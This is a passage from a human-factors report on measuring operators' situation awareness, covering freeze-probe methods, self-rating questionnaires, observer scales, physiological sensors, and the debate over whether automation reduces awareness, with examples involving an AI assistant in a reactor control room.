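Process operators often care more about how a value is changing than about the exact number. Researchers at Norway's Halden Reactor Project therefore adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms in the 1990s. In their Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), the simulation still freezes, but operators answer questions about whether a value has changed recently, how it compares with normal, and how it will develop over the next few minutes.

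SACRI's scoring comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to notice a change from the tendency to report one. A hit is a real change that the operator reports. A false alarm is a change that she reports although the value was steady. If H is the share of real changes she reports and F the share of steady values she wrongly reports as changed, the score is

A′ = 1 − ¼ [F/H + (1 − H)/(1 − F)].

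The formula applies when H is at least as large as F. A score of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0.5 means chance.

Suppose ten values have changed and ten have not. One operator reports eight of the real changes and two false ones, so her A′ is 0.88. A second operator reports nine real changes and seven false ones, and her A′ is only 0.72 because she says that nearly everything has changed. A′ is therefore useful for testing an assistant that issues many warnings. Operators who use one may report more real changes only because they have come to expect trouble everywhere, which would look like better awareness if only hits were counted.

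### How strong is the evidence?

Moens and colleagues examined 14 reviews covering 38 measurement tools and at least 477 original studies. They concluded that SAGAT has the best evidence of validity, meaning that it measures what researchers want it to measure. One test of validity is sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference in awareness that researchers expected from theory, for example between experts and novices or between two displays.

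| Method | Detected the expected difference | Harmed performance or workload |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT, all studies | 85.5% of 152 studies | 0 of 11 studies |
| SAGAT, used as intended | 94% of 64 studies | Not reported separately |
| SPAM | 64% | 6 of 15 studies |
| SACRI | 75% of 4 studies | Not reported |

"As intended" means that the researchers froze the scenario, analysed the answers by level or by question, and had enough participants. The figures for SAGAT and SPAM come from *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021), a synthesis of 243 studies. It also reports a sensitivity of 73 per cent for other real-time probes.

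Endsley, who did the main evaluation of SAGAT, also devised the method and the three-level model it is based on. Moens and colleagues acknowledge that this is a concern but point out that many different researchers ran the original studies, which number more than 200 and cover a wide range of fields. This gives some reassurance about the data, but less about how Endsley counted the results, which is the subject of the main criticism.

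Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, examined the version of Endsley's analysis that appeared online in 2019, focusing on how well awareness predicts performance. Endsley gave a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant, even if many others were not, and then averaged only the correlations that reached or nearly reached significance. Endsley justified this by correctly noting that not every aspect of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, but the conclusion is circular because Endsley used the results themselves to decide which correlations were relevant.

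The rule makes success very likely. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29 and a study tests 24 people, the median in the papers Bakdash and colleagues examined. A single correlation would then be significant 41 per cent of the time. With three correlations, also the median number, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 per cent.

Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and used all 241 reported correlations. The average was 0.29, compared with 0.46 after Endsley's filtering. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance associated with awareness, which falls from 21 to 8 per cent. Results also varied so widely that the true correlation for a new case could plausibly be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.66. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers left out 139 other correlations or reported only that they were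 not significant.

Two larger syntheses also found a moderate link between situation awareness and performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022), in *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, collected 678 effects from 77 papers and found that average effects were roughly medium in size across the measures. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Ergonomics*, combined 265 effects from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Among the factors it examined, task type was the most strongly associated with awareness, which is a reason not to compare scores from different tasks.

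Because SAGAT scores correlate only moderately with performance, researchers can't use them as a substitute for measuring it. If an assistant raises the score by ten points, researchers still have to check whether the plant runs better. The moderate correlation doesn't show that probe questions are bad measures of awareness, since in Endsley's model good awareness doesn't guarantee good performance.

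The sensitivity figures may have a similar weakness. Bakdash and colleagues did not recalculate them, but they note that Endsley again counted a study as a success if it had at least one significant result. If an experiment compares two groups on ten independent questions and no real difference exists, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. The rise from 85.5 to 94 per cent is also hard to interpret for this reason. Analysing answers by level or question may make the measure more sensitive, but it also adds comparisons, which raises the chance of a significant result even when there is no real difference.

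Chance alone is very unlikely to produce the 94 per cent figure, since that would take about 55 independent comparisons in every study. SAGAT clearly detects differences in awareness. The figure is much less useful for judging how large those differences were or how likely a small new study is to find one.

Moens and colleagues describe SAGAT as a better predictor of performance than SPAM, whereas Endsley's abstract describes the two methods as equally predictive. SAGAT's advantage therefore rests mainly on its higher sensitivity and on the lack of evidence that it disturbs performance.

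There is far less evidence about reliability, meaning whether a measure gives consistent results. One review in Moens and colleagues' sample covered five SAGAT studies and found evidence of reliability in only two, and that evidence was positive but of low quality. Another review reported a study of nursing students in which Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.373 to 0.723. Alpha rises towards 1 when people who do well on one question also do well on the others, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7. Moens and colleagues found no evidence on the reliability of real-time probes or SAGAT's variants.

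Low alphas are a weaker objection to SAGAT than to a personality test. An operator can know the temperature and not the pressure, and a good set of questions should reveal that, even though such gaps lower alpha. A better check would be to test the same operators in two equivalent scenarios and see whether those who did well in one also did well in the other. Without such evidence, researchers have little basis for calling one operator more aware than another, though they can still compare groups.

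### Memory, interruptions and hints

Critics have suspected that SAGAT mostly tests memory because the screens go blank. Endsley concluded that it does not depend too heavily on memory, and the analysis found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. This addresses the worry that people with good memories will score well whatever they understand. It doesn't fully address the objection that operators deliberately don't memorize values they can look up on the screen. That objection applies mainly to questions about single readings, such as the valve position the veteran can't recall. SPAM avoids this problem but has the difficulties with response times.

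Freezes could also disrupt the work. The eleven SAGAT studies that looked for harm to performance or workload found none, but eleven studies are too few to rule it out. If freezes caused detectable harm in a fifth of such studies, there would still be a nearly 9 per cent chance (0.8¹¹) that all eleven would find none. Small studies can also miss a real effect, as Bakdash and colleagues point out. Some participants have complained about the interruptions, which could make it harder to get busy professionals to come back for a second session.

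A harder problem is that the questions may change the awareness they are supposed to measure. The reactor operator may not have thought about water pressure until a question mentions it. When the simulation resumes, she opens the cooling-water page and finds the failing pump. Her performance has not suffered and may have improved, so a study that checks only for worse performance would miss the effect. Moens and colleagues regard this as an open question.

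To test whether a probe question prompts operators to check what it mentions, researchers could ask half the operators about the water pressure and the other half about something else, then use the log to see which group opens the cooling-water page sooner after the freeze. They can also avoid the most revealing wording, and they should ask why the reactor is warming before they ask what the assistant will do if the pressure falls.

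The scoring is objective, but experts choose the questions, and careful scoring can't make up for poor questions. Moens and colleagues suspect that published studies have better questions than unpublished ones, which would make SAGAT look more valid than it is in everyday use. They urge researchers to publish their questions so that others can judge and reuse them.

### Should the assistant's screen stay visible?

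When an operator uses an AI assistant, it is less obvious what the instruction to "hide the displays" covers. A chat window may contain the reactor's temperature, a diagnosis and a forecast, so if it stays visible during a freeze, the operator can copy many of her answers from it.

If researchers hide both the plant displays and the chat window, they measure what the operator knows without looking, whether she learned it from a gauge or from the assistant. Hiding both is the right choice for testing whether the assistant has changed her awareness, because operators with and without it answer under the same conditions. If researchers hide only the plant displays, operators with an assistant can still consult the chat window, and a higher score could mean only that the window contained the answers.

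Leaving the chat window visible can still show whether an operator has independent knowledge that conflicts with the assistant and is willing to use it. Suppose the window shows normal water pressure. An operator who answers "normal" may have read that from the window, but one who answers "low" must have learned it elsewhere. Researchers should report this result separately from the operator's awareness score.

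They can also hide the assistant and leave the plant displays on. Timed questions, as in SPAM, then measure how quickly the operator can work out the plant's state from the instruments alone. This is closer to what she would face if the assistant stopped working. An operator who has used the assistant for months might do worse than her closed-book score suggests, because she has forgotten where to look.

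SPAM usually keeps everything visible, so researchers have to decide whether the operator may put the question to the assistant. If she may, a fast correct answer could come from her own understanding, from knowing which page to open or from typing a good query. Her response time would also include the assistant's reply time, so a slower assistant would make her seem less aware. Researchers could log the pages she opens and the queries she types to see which source she used and how much of the delay came from the assistant.

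Researchers who treat awareness as a property of people and technology together may prefer to let the operator query the assistant while she answers the probe questions, since she could do so in real work. This measures how well the two answer as a pair. If the assistant has the old gauge's reading, the pair can give a quick and confident wrong answer, and only questioning the operator with the chat window hidden will show whether she knew the correct one.

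## What do questionnaires, observers and body signals measure?

Probe questions require a simulation that researchers can freeze or an operator who has time to answer while working, and many control rooms have neither. Researchers can instead ask operators afterwards how aware they felt, have an expert watch them, or record their eye, brain and heart activity. These methods fit more easily into real work, but they measure only indirectly what operators know.

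### SART and its arithmetic

The best-known questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor described in 1990. After a task, the operator gives ten ratings from 1 (low) to 7 (high), and researchers add up the ratings within each of three groups.

| Dimension | What the operator rates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Demand on attention | How unstable, complex and variable the situation was | 3–21 |
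| Supply of attention | How alert she was, how well she concentrated, how widely she spread her attention, and how much mental capacity she had to spare | 4–28 |
| Understanding | How much information she had, how good it was, and how familiar the situation was | 3–21 |

The score is SA = understanding − (demand − supply).

Suppose the reactor operator's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 14 for supply. Her score is 15 − (12 − 14) = 17. The plant then installs an assistant that sorts alarms and fills in the shift log. In the same scenario, she now rates demand at 7 and everything else as before, so her score rises by five points to 15 − (7 − 14) = 22, although she knows no more about the reactors and rates her understanding the same.

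The score can rise even if she feels that she understands less. If her rating of understanding falls from 15 to 12 while demand falls from 12 to 7, the total rises by two points to 19. Spare mental capacity is also one of the supply ratings, so an assistant that does some of her work can raise the score both by lowering demand and by increasing supply.

Most assistants are supposed to reduce workload, so when researchers compare work with and without one, a higher SART score may only mean that the shift was easier. Researchers should report SART's three dimensions separately and treat only understanding as a rating of awareness. They should also state their formula, since versions differ. For example, a control-room study discussed later in this report used an altered index.

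### What self-ratings follow

Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between SART self-ratings and scores on probe questions, though a few found moderate correlations. If the ratings reflected knowledge, operators who rated themselves highly would also do well on the probe questions. Results were also inconsistent for the Crew Awareness Rating Scale (CARS) and the related Mission Awareness Rating Scale (MARS). LETSSA, a questionnaire for monotonous work, correlated with SAGAT, but only in one study, in a train simulator.

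When two measures disagree, either could be wrong. All of this evidence comes from a review by Endsley, who devised SAGAT and attributes the disagreement to SART. The stronger argument against self-ratings is that they correlate with people's confidence and workload.

SART scores correlate positively with workload in the studies that Moens and colleagues cite, which is odd because the SART formula subtracts demand. Perhaps people who work hard also rate their alertness and concentration highly, which raises the supply score. An assistant that reduces workload could therefore raise or lower the total, depending on which ratings change most.

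Operators can also rate their own understanding by how well things turned out. If the failing pump recovers by itself just after the operator opens the valve, the temperature falls and she might rate her understanding highly, although she was wrong about the cause throughout. An operator who diagnosed the pump correctly but couldn't prevent the alarm might rate herself lower.

SART is the most popular of these questionnaires, but Moens and colleagues found no evidence on its reliability in the reviews they examined. They did find such evidence for two lesser-known questionnaires. One for nursing students had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76, and one for athletes gave similar results when people took it twice.

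How aware operators feel is still worth measuring, because it affects whether they check the assistant. Ratings can also show whether operators would accept a new tool, and they take very little effort to collect in a working plant or a real emergency. However, a single rating at the end of a shift can't show when an operator lost track of the situation.

### A security system judged by its users

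PRAETORIAN, a European research project, built a set of tools for security managers at ports, hospitals, power plants and other linked sites. The tools combine alerts from cameras, drone detectors and computer networks, predict knock-on effects at other sites and recommend a response. Piekert, Stelkens-Kobsch and colleagues (2025), in *A human factor–centric validation of a security management system*, asked 24 staff from such organisations to judge the tools.

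The researchers held four one-day exercises by video conference. They used slides to talk participants through an attack, and in most cases the developers demonstrated the tools on a shared screen. Some participants missed one exercise because of a strike and watched a recording instead. Everyone then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that the system "will enhance my situation awareness" averaged 4.13, well above the pass mark of 3, the neutral answer.

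That rating is a prediction by people who had mostly watched a demonstration. None of them managed an attack both with and without the system, and the researchers collected no probe answers or performance data. Participants also slightly agreed that the system displayed too much information (3.13), which could reduce awareness in a real emergency. Piekert and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and limited hands-on experience, and recommend realistic simulations that also record response times.

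In one of their scenarios, attackers take control of a hydropower plant, and the resulting flood and power cut threaten a hospital downstream. Researchers could use this scenario to test situation awareness by freezing the exercise and asking the hospital's security manager which systems the attackers control and what will happen to the hospital next. They could then compare the answers of managers who have the tools with those of managers who don't. The existing ratings support only the claim that the staff liked the idea and expected it to help.

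### Comparing confidence with knowledge

Felt awareness is much more informative when researchers can compare it with actual knowledge. McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, describes a way to measure both at once in military exercises. The operator reads statements about the situation, marks each one true or false, and rates her confidence in each answer. As with SAGAT, researchers derive the statements from an analysis of what the operator needs to know.

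A simple bias score is an operator's average confidence minus the share of statements she judged correctly. A positive score means she is overconfident, and a negative one means she is underconfident.

In this invented example, two operators, one with the assistant and one without, judge the same ten statements about the reactors. They rate their confidence from 50 per cent (a pure guess) to 100 per cent.

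| | Correct | Average confidence | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator without the assistant, all statements | 7 of 10 | 72% | +2 |
| Operator with the assistant, all statements | 6 of 10 | 88% | +28 |
| Statements on what the assistant reported correctly | 5 of 5 | 92% | −8 |
| Statements on what it got wrong or left out | 1 of 5 | 84% | +64 |

The operator with the assistant feels better informed than her colleague but knows less, so a self-rating alone would have ranked her higher. The last two rows divide up her answers. On matters the assistant got wrong or left out, she did worse than chance. She was almost as confident about those answers as about the rest, so she couldn't use her confidence to decide which ones to check.

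Ten statements are too few to measure one person's bias reliably. The standard error of her 60 per cent is √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 15 percentage points, so her overall bias of 28 points is less than twice its standard error. Researchers need more statements, or an average over many operators. They must also report accuracy alongside bias, because an operator who guesses every answer and says so will have a bias of about zero.

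McGuinness used five verbal categories, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, but considered the scale open to review. Percentages are easier to use because researchers can subtract them without first deciding what number "moderate" stands for. McGuinness cites a 1997 study by Lee and colleagues that used a 50 to 100 per cent scale with drivers who received electronic safety messages. Older drivers were slightly less accurate than younger ones and clearly more overconfident.

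A later version of the method, described in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)* (Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues, 2018), also measures how readily people accept information as true. Like SACRI, it uses signal detection theory to separate this readiness from the ability to tell true statements from false ones. The paper calls this readiness "bias" too, but it is different from overconfidence. An operator who has just read a fluent summary might mark more statements true, including false ones. If eight of the ten statements were true, she could score 80 per cent by marking them all true, so the set should contain about as many false statements as true ones.

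The evidence for the method is promising but limited. Moens and colleagues report that it detected the expected difference in awareness in four of six studies. In one study, people who answered more accurately gave lower SART ratings, while more confident people gave higher ones. This is consistent with SART measuring confidence, though it is only one study.

### What an observer can see

An expert can also rate an operator's awareness by watching her. *Using Observer Ratings to Assess Situational Awareness in Tactical Air Environments*, a 1995 conference paper by Bell and Waag, describes early attempts in fighter squadrons. In the Situation Awareness Behavioral Rating System (SABARS), observers rate specific actions that help people build and keep awareness. At the reactor, these might include opening the cooling-water page before accepting a diagnosis, or asking the field technician to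 inspect the pump. SABARS ratings correlated with SAGAT scores in an infantry study with only 14 participants.

Hospitals use observer scales more than any other setting. Most of these scales cover several "non-technical skills", such as communication, teamwork and situation awareness. Experts tend to agree least when rating situation awareness. With NOTSS, a scale for surgeons, Moens and colleagues report good agreement between raters in some categories but poor reliability for awareness, and a revised version of another scale, NOTECHS, had the same problem. Agreement was also lowest for awareness on ANTS, a scale for anaesthetists. Good reliability for a whole scale is therefore weak evidence that its awareness rating is reliable.

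Communication is easier to rate than situation awareness because the observer can hear it. An operator who silently opens a valve may have understood the state of the plant, or she may have accepted the assistant's message without thinking. Researchers have mostly validated observer rating scales against other rating scales, but two groups of observers can misread the same behaviour in the same way. The few studies that compared ratings with outcomes had inconsistent results, though one found fewer surgical errors among teams with higher NOTECHS ratings.

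Observer scales are useful for training because an instructor can tell an operator which checks she skipped. They are also useful for teams that talk as they work. A chat assistant could make the observer's job harder if operators type questions to it that they used to ask each other aloud. Observers would then need to read the chat log as well as watch the room.

### Eyes, brain and heart

Sensors can record an operator continuously without her having to answer questions. Eye trackers show where she looks and for how long. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Other sensors record her heartbeat or the small changes in skin conductance that come with sweating.

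The counts in this table come from Moens and colleagues' summary of the systematic review *Physiological measurements of situation awareness*. The skin conductance result and some of the confounding factors come from another review of the field, *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (Sekkati, Lam and colleagues, 2026).

| Signal | What it can indicate | Studies that found a correlation with awareness | What else affects it |
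|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | Where attention goes, mostly level 1 | 4 of 10 with SAGAT or a variant, 3 of 5 with SART, 1 of 2 with CARS | Workload, emotion, the task, lighting |
| EEG | Attention and recognition, within fractions of a second | 3 of 3 with probe questions | Workload, movement |
| Heart rate and related measures | Effort and arousal, over longer periods | 2 of 3 with SAGAT, 2 of 3 with self-ratings | Workload, stress, length of the task |
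| Skin conductance | Arousal | Mixed results | Workload, stress |

The figure of four in ten for eye movements is weaker than it looks, because a study counted if *any* of its eye measures correlated with SAGAT. Like Endsley's sensitivity figures for SAGAT, it may therefore include chance results. The pattern across measures is more encouraging. Measures that people control, such as how often and how long they look at something, correlated with awareness, while blink rate and pupil size did not. (A separate review of driving studies did find a link with pupil size.)

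Heart rate is harder to interpret. In two of three studies, people with better SAGAT scores had a higher average heart rate. But the reactor operator's pulse may rise because she has noticed the falling pressure, because she is struggling with the assistant, or because she is worrying about something else. Sekkati and colleagues associate slow signals like heart rate with comprehension and projection, the higher levels of awareness, but acknowledge that these signals often reflect workload or arousal more generally. This link is therefore an interpretation, and the samples were often small, sometimes with fewer than 20 participants.

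Workload is the most serious confounder because it often changes with awareness. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload increased in a task with unmanned vehicles. In such a task, a sensor that detected only workload would seem to predict awareness quite well.

An assistant can break this connection by making the operator's work much easier without teaching her anything about the pump. A model trained on unassisted operators, who are usually well informed when they are calm, would then overestimate her awareness, the same mistake as in the SART example. To detect this, researchers have to measure awareness and workload separately in the same people, and they need conditions in which one changes and the other doesn't. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and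 colleagues, 2025) took both measurements while recording brain signals.

### Predicting awareness from sensors

The most thorough recent attempt, *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025), used six kinds of sensor on 31 people. (This is Tristan Endsley, not the Endsley who proposed the three-level model.) Participants ran a simulated aircraft, watching gauges, taking over when the autopilot failed, answering radio calls and managing fuel. The simulation froze twelve times, and each time they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. The researchers then built statistical models to predict participants' scores from the body signals alone.

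They measured accuracy on data held back from the models, using

Q² = 1 − Σ(actual score − predicted score)² / Σ(actual score − average score)².

A perfect prediction gives 1. Predicting the average every time gives 0, and a model that does worse than that gives a negative number.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model choosing from all signals | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
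| Six single-sensor predictions, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Even for the best result, 0.48, the typical error was only about 28 per cent smaller than it would have been from guessing the average every time (1 − √0.52). Comprehension was the hardest level to predict, and it is the level at which the reactor operator goes wrong when she accepts the wrong cause.

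To check whether the models had found a real pattern, the researchers shuffled the awareness scores 50 times and rebuilt the models each time. None of the rebuilt models did as well as the originals, so the signals seem to contain some information about awareness.

It is less clear that the models would work on a new operator. The researchers left out whole participants when choosing between candidate models, but for the accuracy figures they held back a fifth of the data in each of five rounds, and every participant appeared in both the training and the test data.

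The scores also overlapped, because the researchers averaged each one with the scores before and after it to reduce noise. Neighbouring averages therefore shared two of their three original scores. Each person contributed about ten scores, so a score in the test data usually had a neighbour in the training data. This could have made the predictions look better than they would be in a new session. Shuffling the scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because it separates the neighbours.

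The experiment also deliberately varied workload, so the models may partly have learned to recognise busy periods. Smith and colleagues conclude that the signals are scientifically informative but may not yet be accurate enough for a system that intervenes during work. Such a system could interrupt an operator who understands the plant, or fail to intervene when an operator doesn't.

Sekkati and colleagues found in 2026 that most datasets in this field still have fewer than 30 participants. They suggest training models on large amounts of sensor data without awareness scores, then adjusting them with a few scored examples. Training the models would then require fewer freezes, but researchers would still need probe questions to check the predictions.

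### Workload and trust as companion measures

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also choose the item in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The six items make 15 pairs, so the score is Σ(w × r)/15, where r is an item's rating and w is the number of times the operator chose it. For example, if an operator rates mental demand at 80 and chooses it five times, that item adds 80 × 5/15, or about 27 points, to the score. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a simple average of the six ratings.

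NASA-TLX measures workload, so it can show whether an assistant made the work easier and whether a change in awareness came with a change in workload. It doesn't measure awareness, though workload and awareness are often related. The reactor operator who accepts "deposits" and opens the valve may report a very low workload. A colleague who notices the low pressure has much better awareness, but she would probably report a higher workload because she has to work out why the pressure conflicts with the message, find the standby pump and watch the clock.

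Trust questionnaires typically ask how much operators agree with statements such as "the system is reliable" or "I am wary of the system". PRAETORIAN's questionnaire had one such item, on whether participants trusted the information the system provided, and the average rating was 3.96 out of 5. Participants had little opportunity to act on that information, so the rating can't show whether they would have relied on it. The rating also doesn't measure awareness, since an operator may trust an assistant because she checks it regularly or because she never checks it.

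Trust can differ from one function to another, so researchers should ask about each function separately. They should also collect ratings before the operator learns whether the advice was right, since a visible failure will probably lower the ratings.

Trust ratings are most useful for explaining reliance that researchers have already observed. Suppose two operators both follow an assistant's wrong recommendation to open a valve. One rates her trust in the assistant at 6 out of 7, and the other rates hers at 2 but says she had no time to check the recommendation. The first may need to learn where the assistant gets its data, while the second would benefit more from seeing the current water pressure next to the recommendation.

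## Did earlier automation reduce situation awareness?

Researchers studied autopilots and decision aids long before chat-based AI assistants existed. In their experiments, participants' situation awareness fell more often than it rose as automation took over more of the work. But the average effect is uncertain, the evidence comes mostly from students doing laboratory tasks, and researchers dispute whether the effect holds for professionals.

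### The lumberjack prediction

The lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, predicts that as the degree of automation (DOA) rises, people perform better and have less work while the automation functions properly, but perform worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues restated this prediction in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation is thought to worsen performance during failures by reducing situation awareness, because people who have lost track of the system are less able to take over.

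The chemical plant could buy either a display that shows the water pressure beside the reactor temperatures or a program that diagnoses faults and chooses the valve setting. The program saves more time on an ordinary night, but when it fails, an operator who has used it has more catching up to do than one who has used the display, because she has not been working out causes herself.

Even if the prediction is right, more automation can still be worth having. If an aid saves B minutes whenever it works and loses L minutes whenever it fails, it saves time on average as long as its failure rate is below B/(B + L). In a hypothetical case where B is 2 and L is 20, the limit is 2/22, or about 9 per cent. But the average time saved is a poor basis for deciding whether to use the aid if one of those 20-minute delays could let a reactor overheat.

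### Eighteen experiments

The main evidence for the prediction is a 2014 meta-analysis co-written by three of the 2020 article's four authors. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as process control, air traffic control and supervising drones.

The researchers ranked the versions of automation within each experiment, starting with manual work at 0. A version ranked higher if it did more of the work at the same stage or also took over a later stage. They then ranked the results. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so two versions tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

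Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). With ties in the results, it is

τ = (C − D)/√[n(n − t)],

where n is the number of pairs of versions and t the number of pairs with tied results. C counts the pairs in which more automation went with a higher result, and D those in which it went with a lower one. Suppose an experiment compares three versions, and awareness is significantly lower with the most automated version than with the other two, which tie. There are three pairs, one tied and two in reverse order, so τ = −2/√6, or −0.82. If no two versions differed significantly, the researchers recorded 0.

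| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau | Direction in single experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 little or no relation, 1 better |

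The averages follow the lumberjack pattern, but tau shows only how consistently the results point in one direction. A tau of −0.29 does not mean that people lost 29 per cent of their awareness. In a two-version experiment, a one-point loss and a thirty-point loss both count as −1 if they are significant, and a large loss counts as 0 if the experiment was too small to detect it.

The results for awareness were not very consistent. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and came from a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.10. The researchers advised caution about the link with awareness. The evidence of a benefit for routine performance is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.0005.

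A bigger problem is what the researchers counted as awareness. Some experiments had used SAGAT and others questionnaires such as SART, whose scores partly track workload. The researchers also accepted errors as indirect evidence, so following wrong advice, or missing an event that the automation failed to announce, could count as poor awareness. A reactor operator who knew that the pressure was low but clicked "accept" anyway would be recorded as unaware. The average therefore mixes what people knew with how far they relied on the machine, and it cannot show whether one caused the other.

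### A boundary between diagnosis and recommendation

The meta-analysis is often cited for the more specific claim that automation does the most harm when it moves from analysing information to selecting actions. Six experiments compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects actions. In those six, the average correlation between degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 across all the experiments that measured such performance. The researchers suggested that operators stay more aware when they choose actions themselves, much as people remember words better when they produce them than when they read them.

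The −0.90 is less decisive than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with results of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. Three of the six measured awareness, with results of −0.71, 0 and 0. These average −0.24, slightly weaker than the −0.29 for all eleven experiments. The boundary may well matter for taking over after a failure, but the pooled data don't show awareness falling more sharply there.

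### Professionals in a nuclear control room

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning argued that such results are weak evidence about complex workplaces. They picked out the four experiments with other participants, who were military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots. The three that measured awareness all had a tau of 0. Without them, the average for awareness moves from −0.29 to −0.40, so the loss comes entirely from the student samples.

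A tau of 0 means only that nobody found a significant difference. One of the three experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition, so they could easily have missed a real loss of situation awareness. The meta-analysis concluded that expertise did not change the pattern, but with so few experiments on professionals, the evidence for either reading is weak.

Jamieson and Skraaning also reported new data from a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station. Eight crews of licensed operators tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure system. Each crew worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedure. In every scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the researchers recorded how the crew dealt with it. They also asked the operators about their workload and whether they felt out of the loop.

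The researchers measured situation awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After each scenario, operators judged whether each of eight process parameters, such as a pressure or a water level, had been important in it. Plant experts had prepared the questions.

Awareness rose with more automation, while performance and workload did not change significantly. The degree of automation accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in awareness scores after other sources of variation were excluded, which is a large effect. The lumberjack model predicted that awareness would fall and that the crews would handle the stuck valve worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded from these results that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

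They also doubt that anyone can rank real automation on a single scale. They cite a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of automation and later revised them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in different combinations that do not form a simple order.

### The reply and the counter-reply

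Wickens and colleagues welcomed an experiment with professionals but denied that it had tested their prediction. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation breaks down or gives wrong advice. Their main objection is that in the simulator the valve failed while the procedure system kept working, and a working aid might well help a crew manage a fault in the plant.

This objection is valid about the prediction. It is also consistent with how Jamieson and Skraaning first presented the data, because their 2018 table lists the performance result under routine performance. But a stuck valve is a realistic problem, and operators need to notice plant faults while their software is running normally. The experiment addresses that situation, but it does not address the reactor operator's, in which the pump fails and the assistant names the wrong cause.

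The reply is also right that the experiment lacked a separate measure of routine performance. The lumberjack effect is the difference between the performance gained when automation works normally and the performance lost when it fails, so researchers cannot calculate it without measuring performance in both conditions.

The awareness measure is the weakest part of the experiment. Wickens and colleagues point out that IPAQ partly tests general knowledge of the plant, which a licensed operator has before the scenario starts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The timing is also a problem, because by the end of a scenario a crew may have worked out what it had missed ten minutes earlier. SAGAT questions during the event would have been much more informative. But general knowledge alone doesn't explain why scores rose with automation,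 because the same crews worked in all four conditions. Perhaps the more automated procedures drew their attention to the parameters that mattered.

With only eight crews, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance. A comparison of two conditions would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference were at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences. Low power can't explain the rise in awareness in the same way, because that effect was large enough to detect. The crews also met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so it is unlikely to have surprised them after the first.

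One set of results did fit the prediction. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and the trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues thought it deserved more weight because the questions about out-of-the-loop problems came closest to the matter in dispute. When professional operators feel they are losing touch with the plant, that is a warning worth taking seriously, and the feeling may affect how they use the system. But it isn't evidence that they knew less, for the same reasons that SART scores are hard to interpret.

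In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning corrected what they called a misrepresentation, answered each of the five criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. On statistical power, they saw no logical reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and they suspected that the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory.

That suspicion may be correct, but a sample of eight crews is too small to confirm it. To show that an effect is trivially small, researchers need an estimate precise enough to rule out larger effects. They could also calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. This can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

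Jamieson and Skraaning have established that designers cannot assume the laboratory pattern holds in a real control room, because hardly anyone has demonstrated it there. Wickens and colleagues have established that the nuclear experiment does not refute the pattern, and they accept that whether it applies to complex workplaces remains an open question. These positions are compatible, and designers still face a plausible risk of unknown size.

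### Ships and submarines

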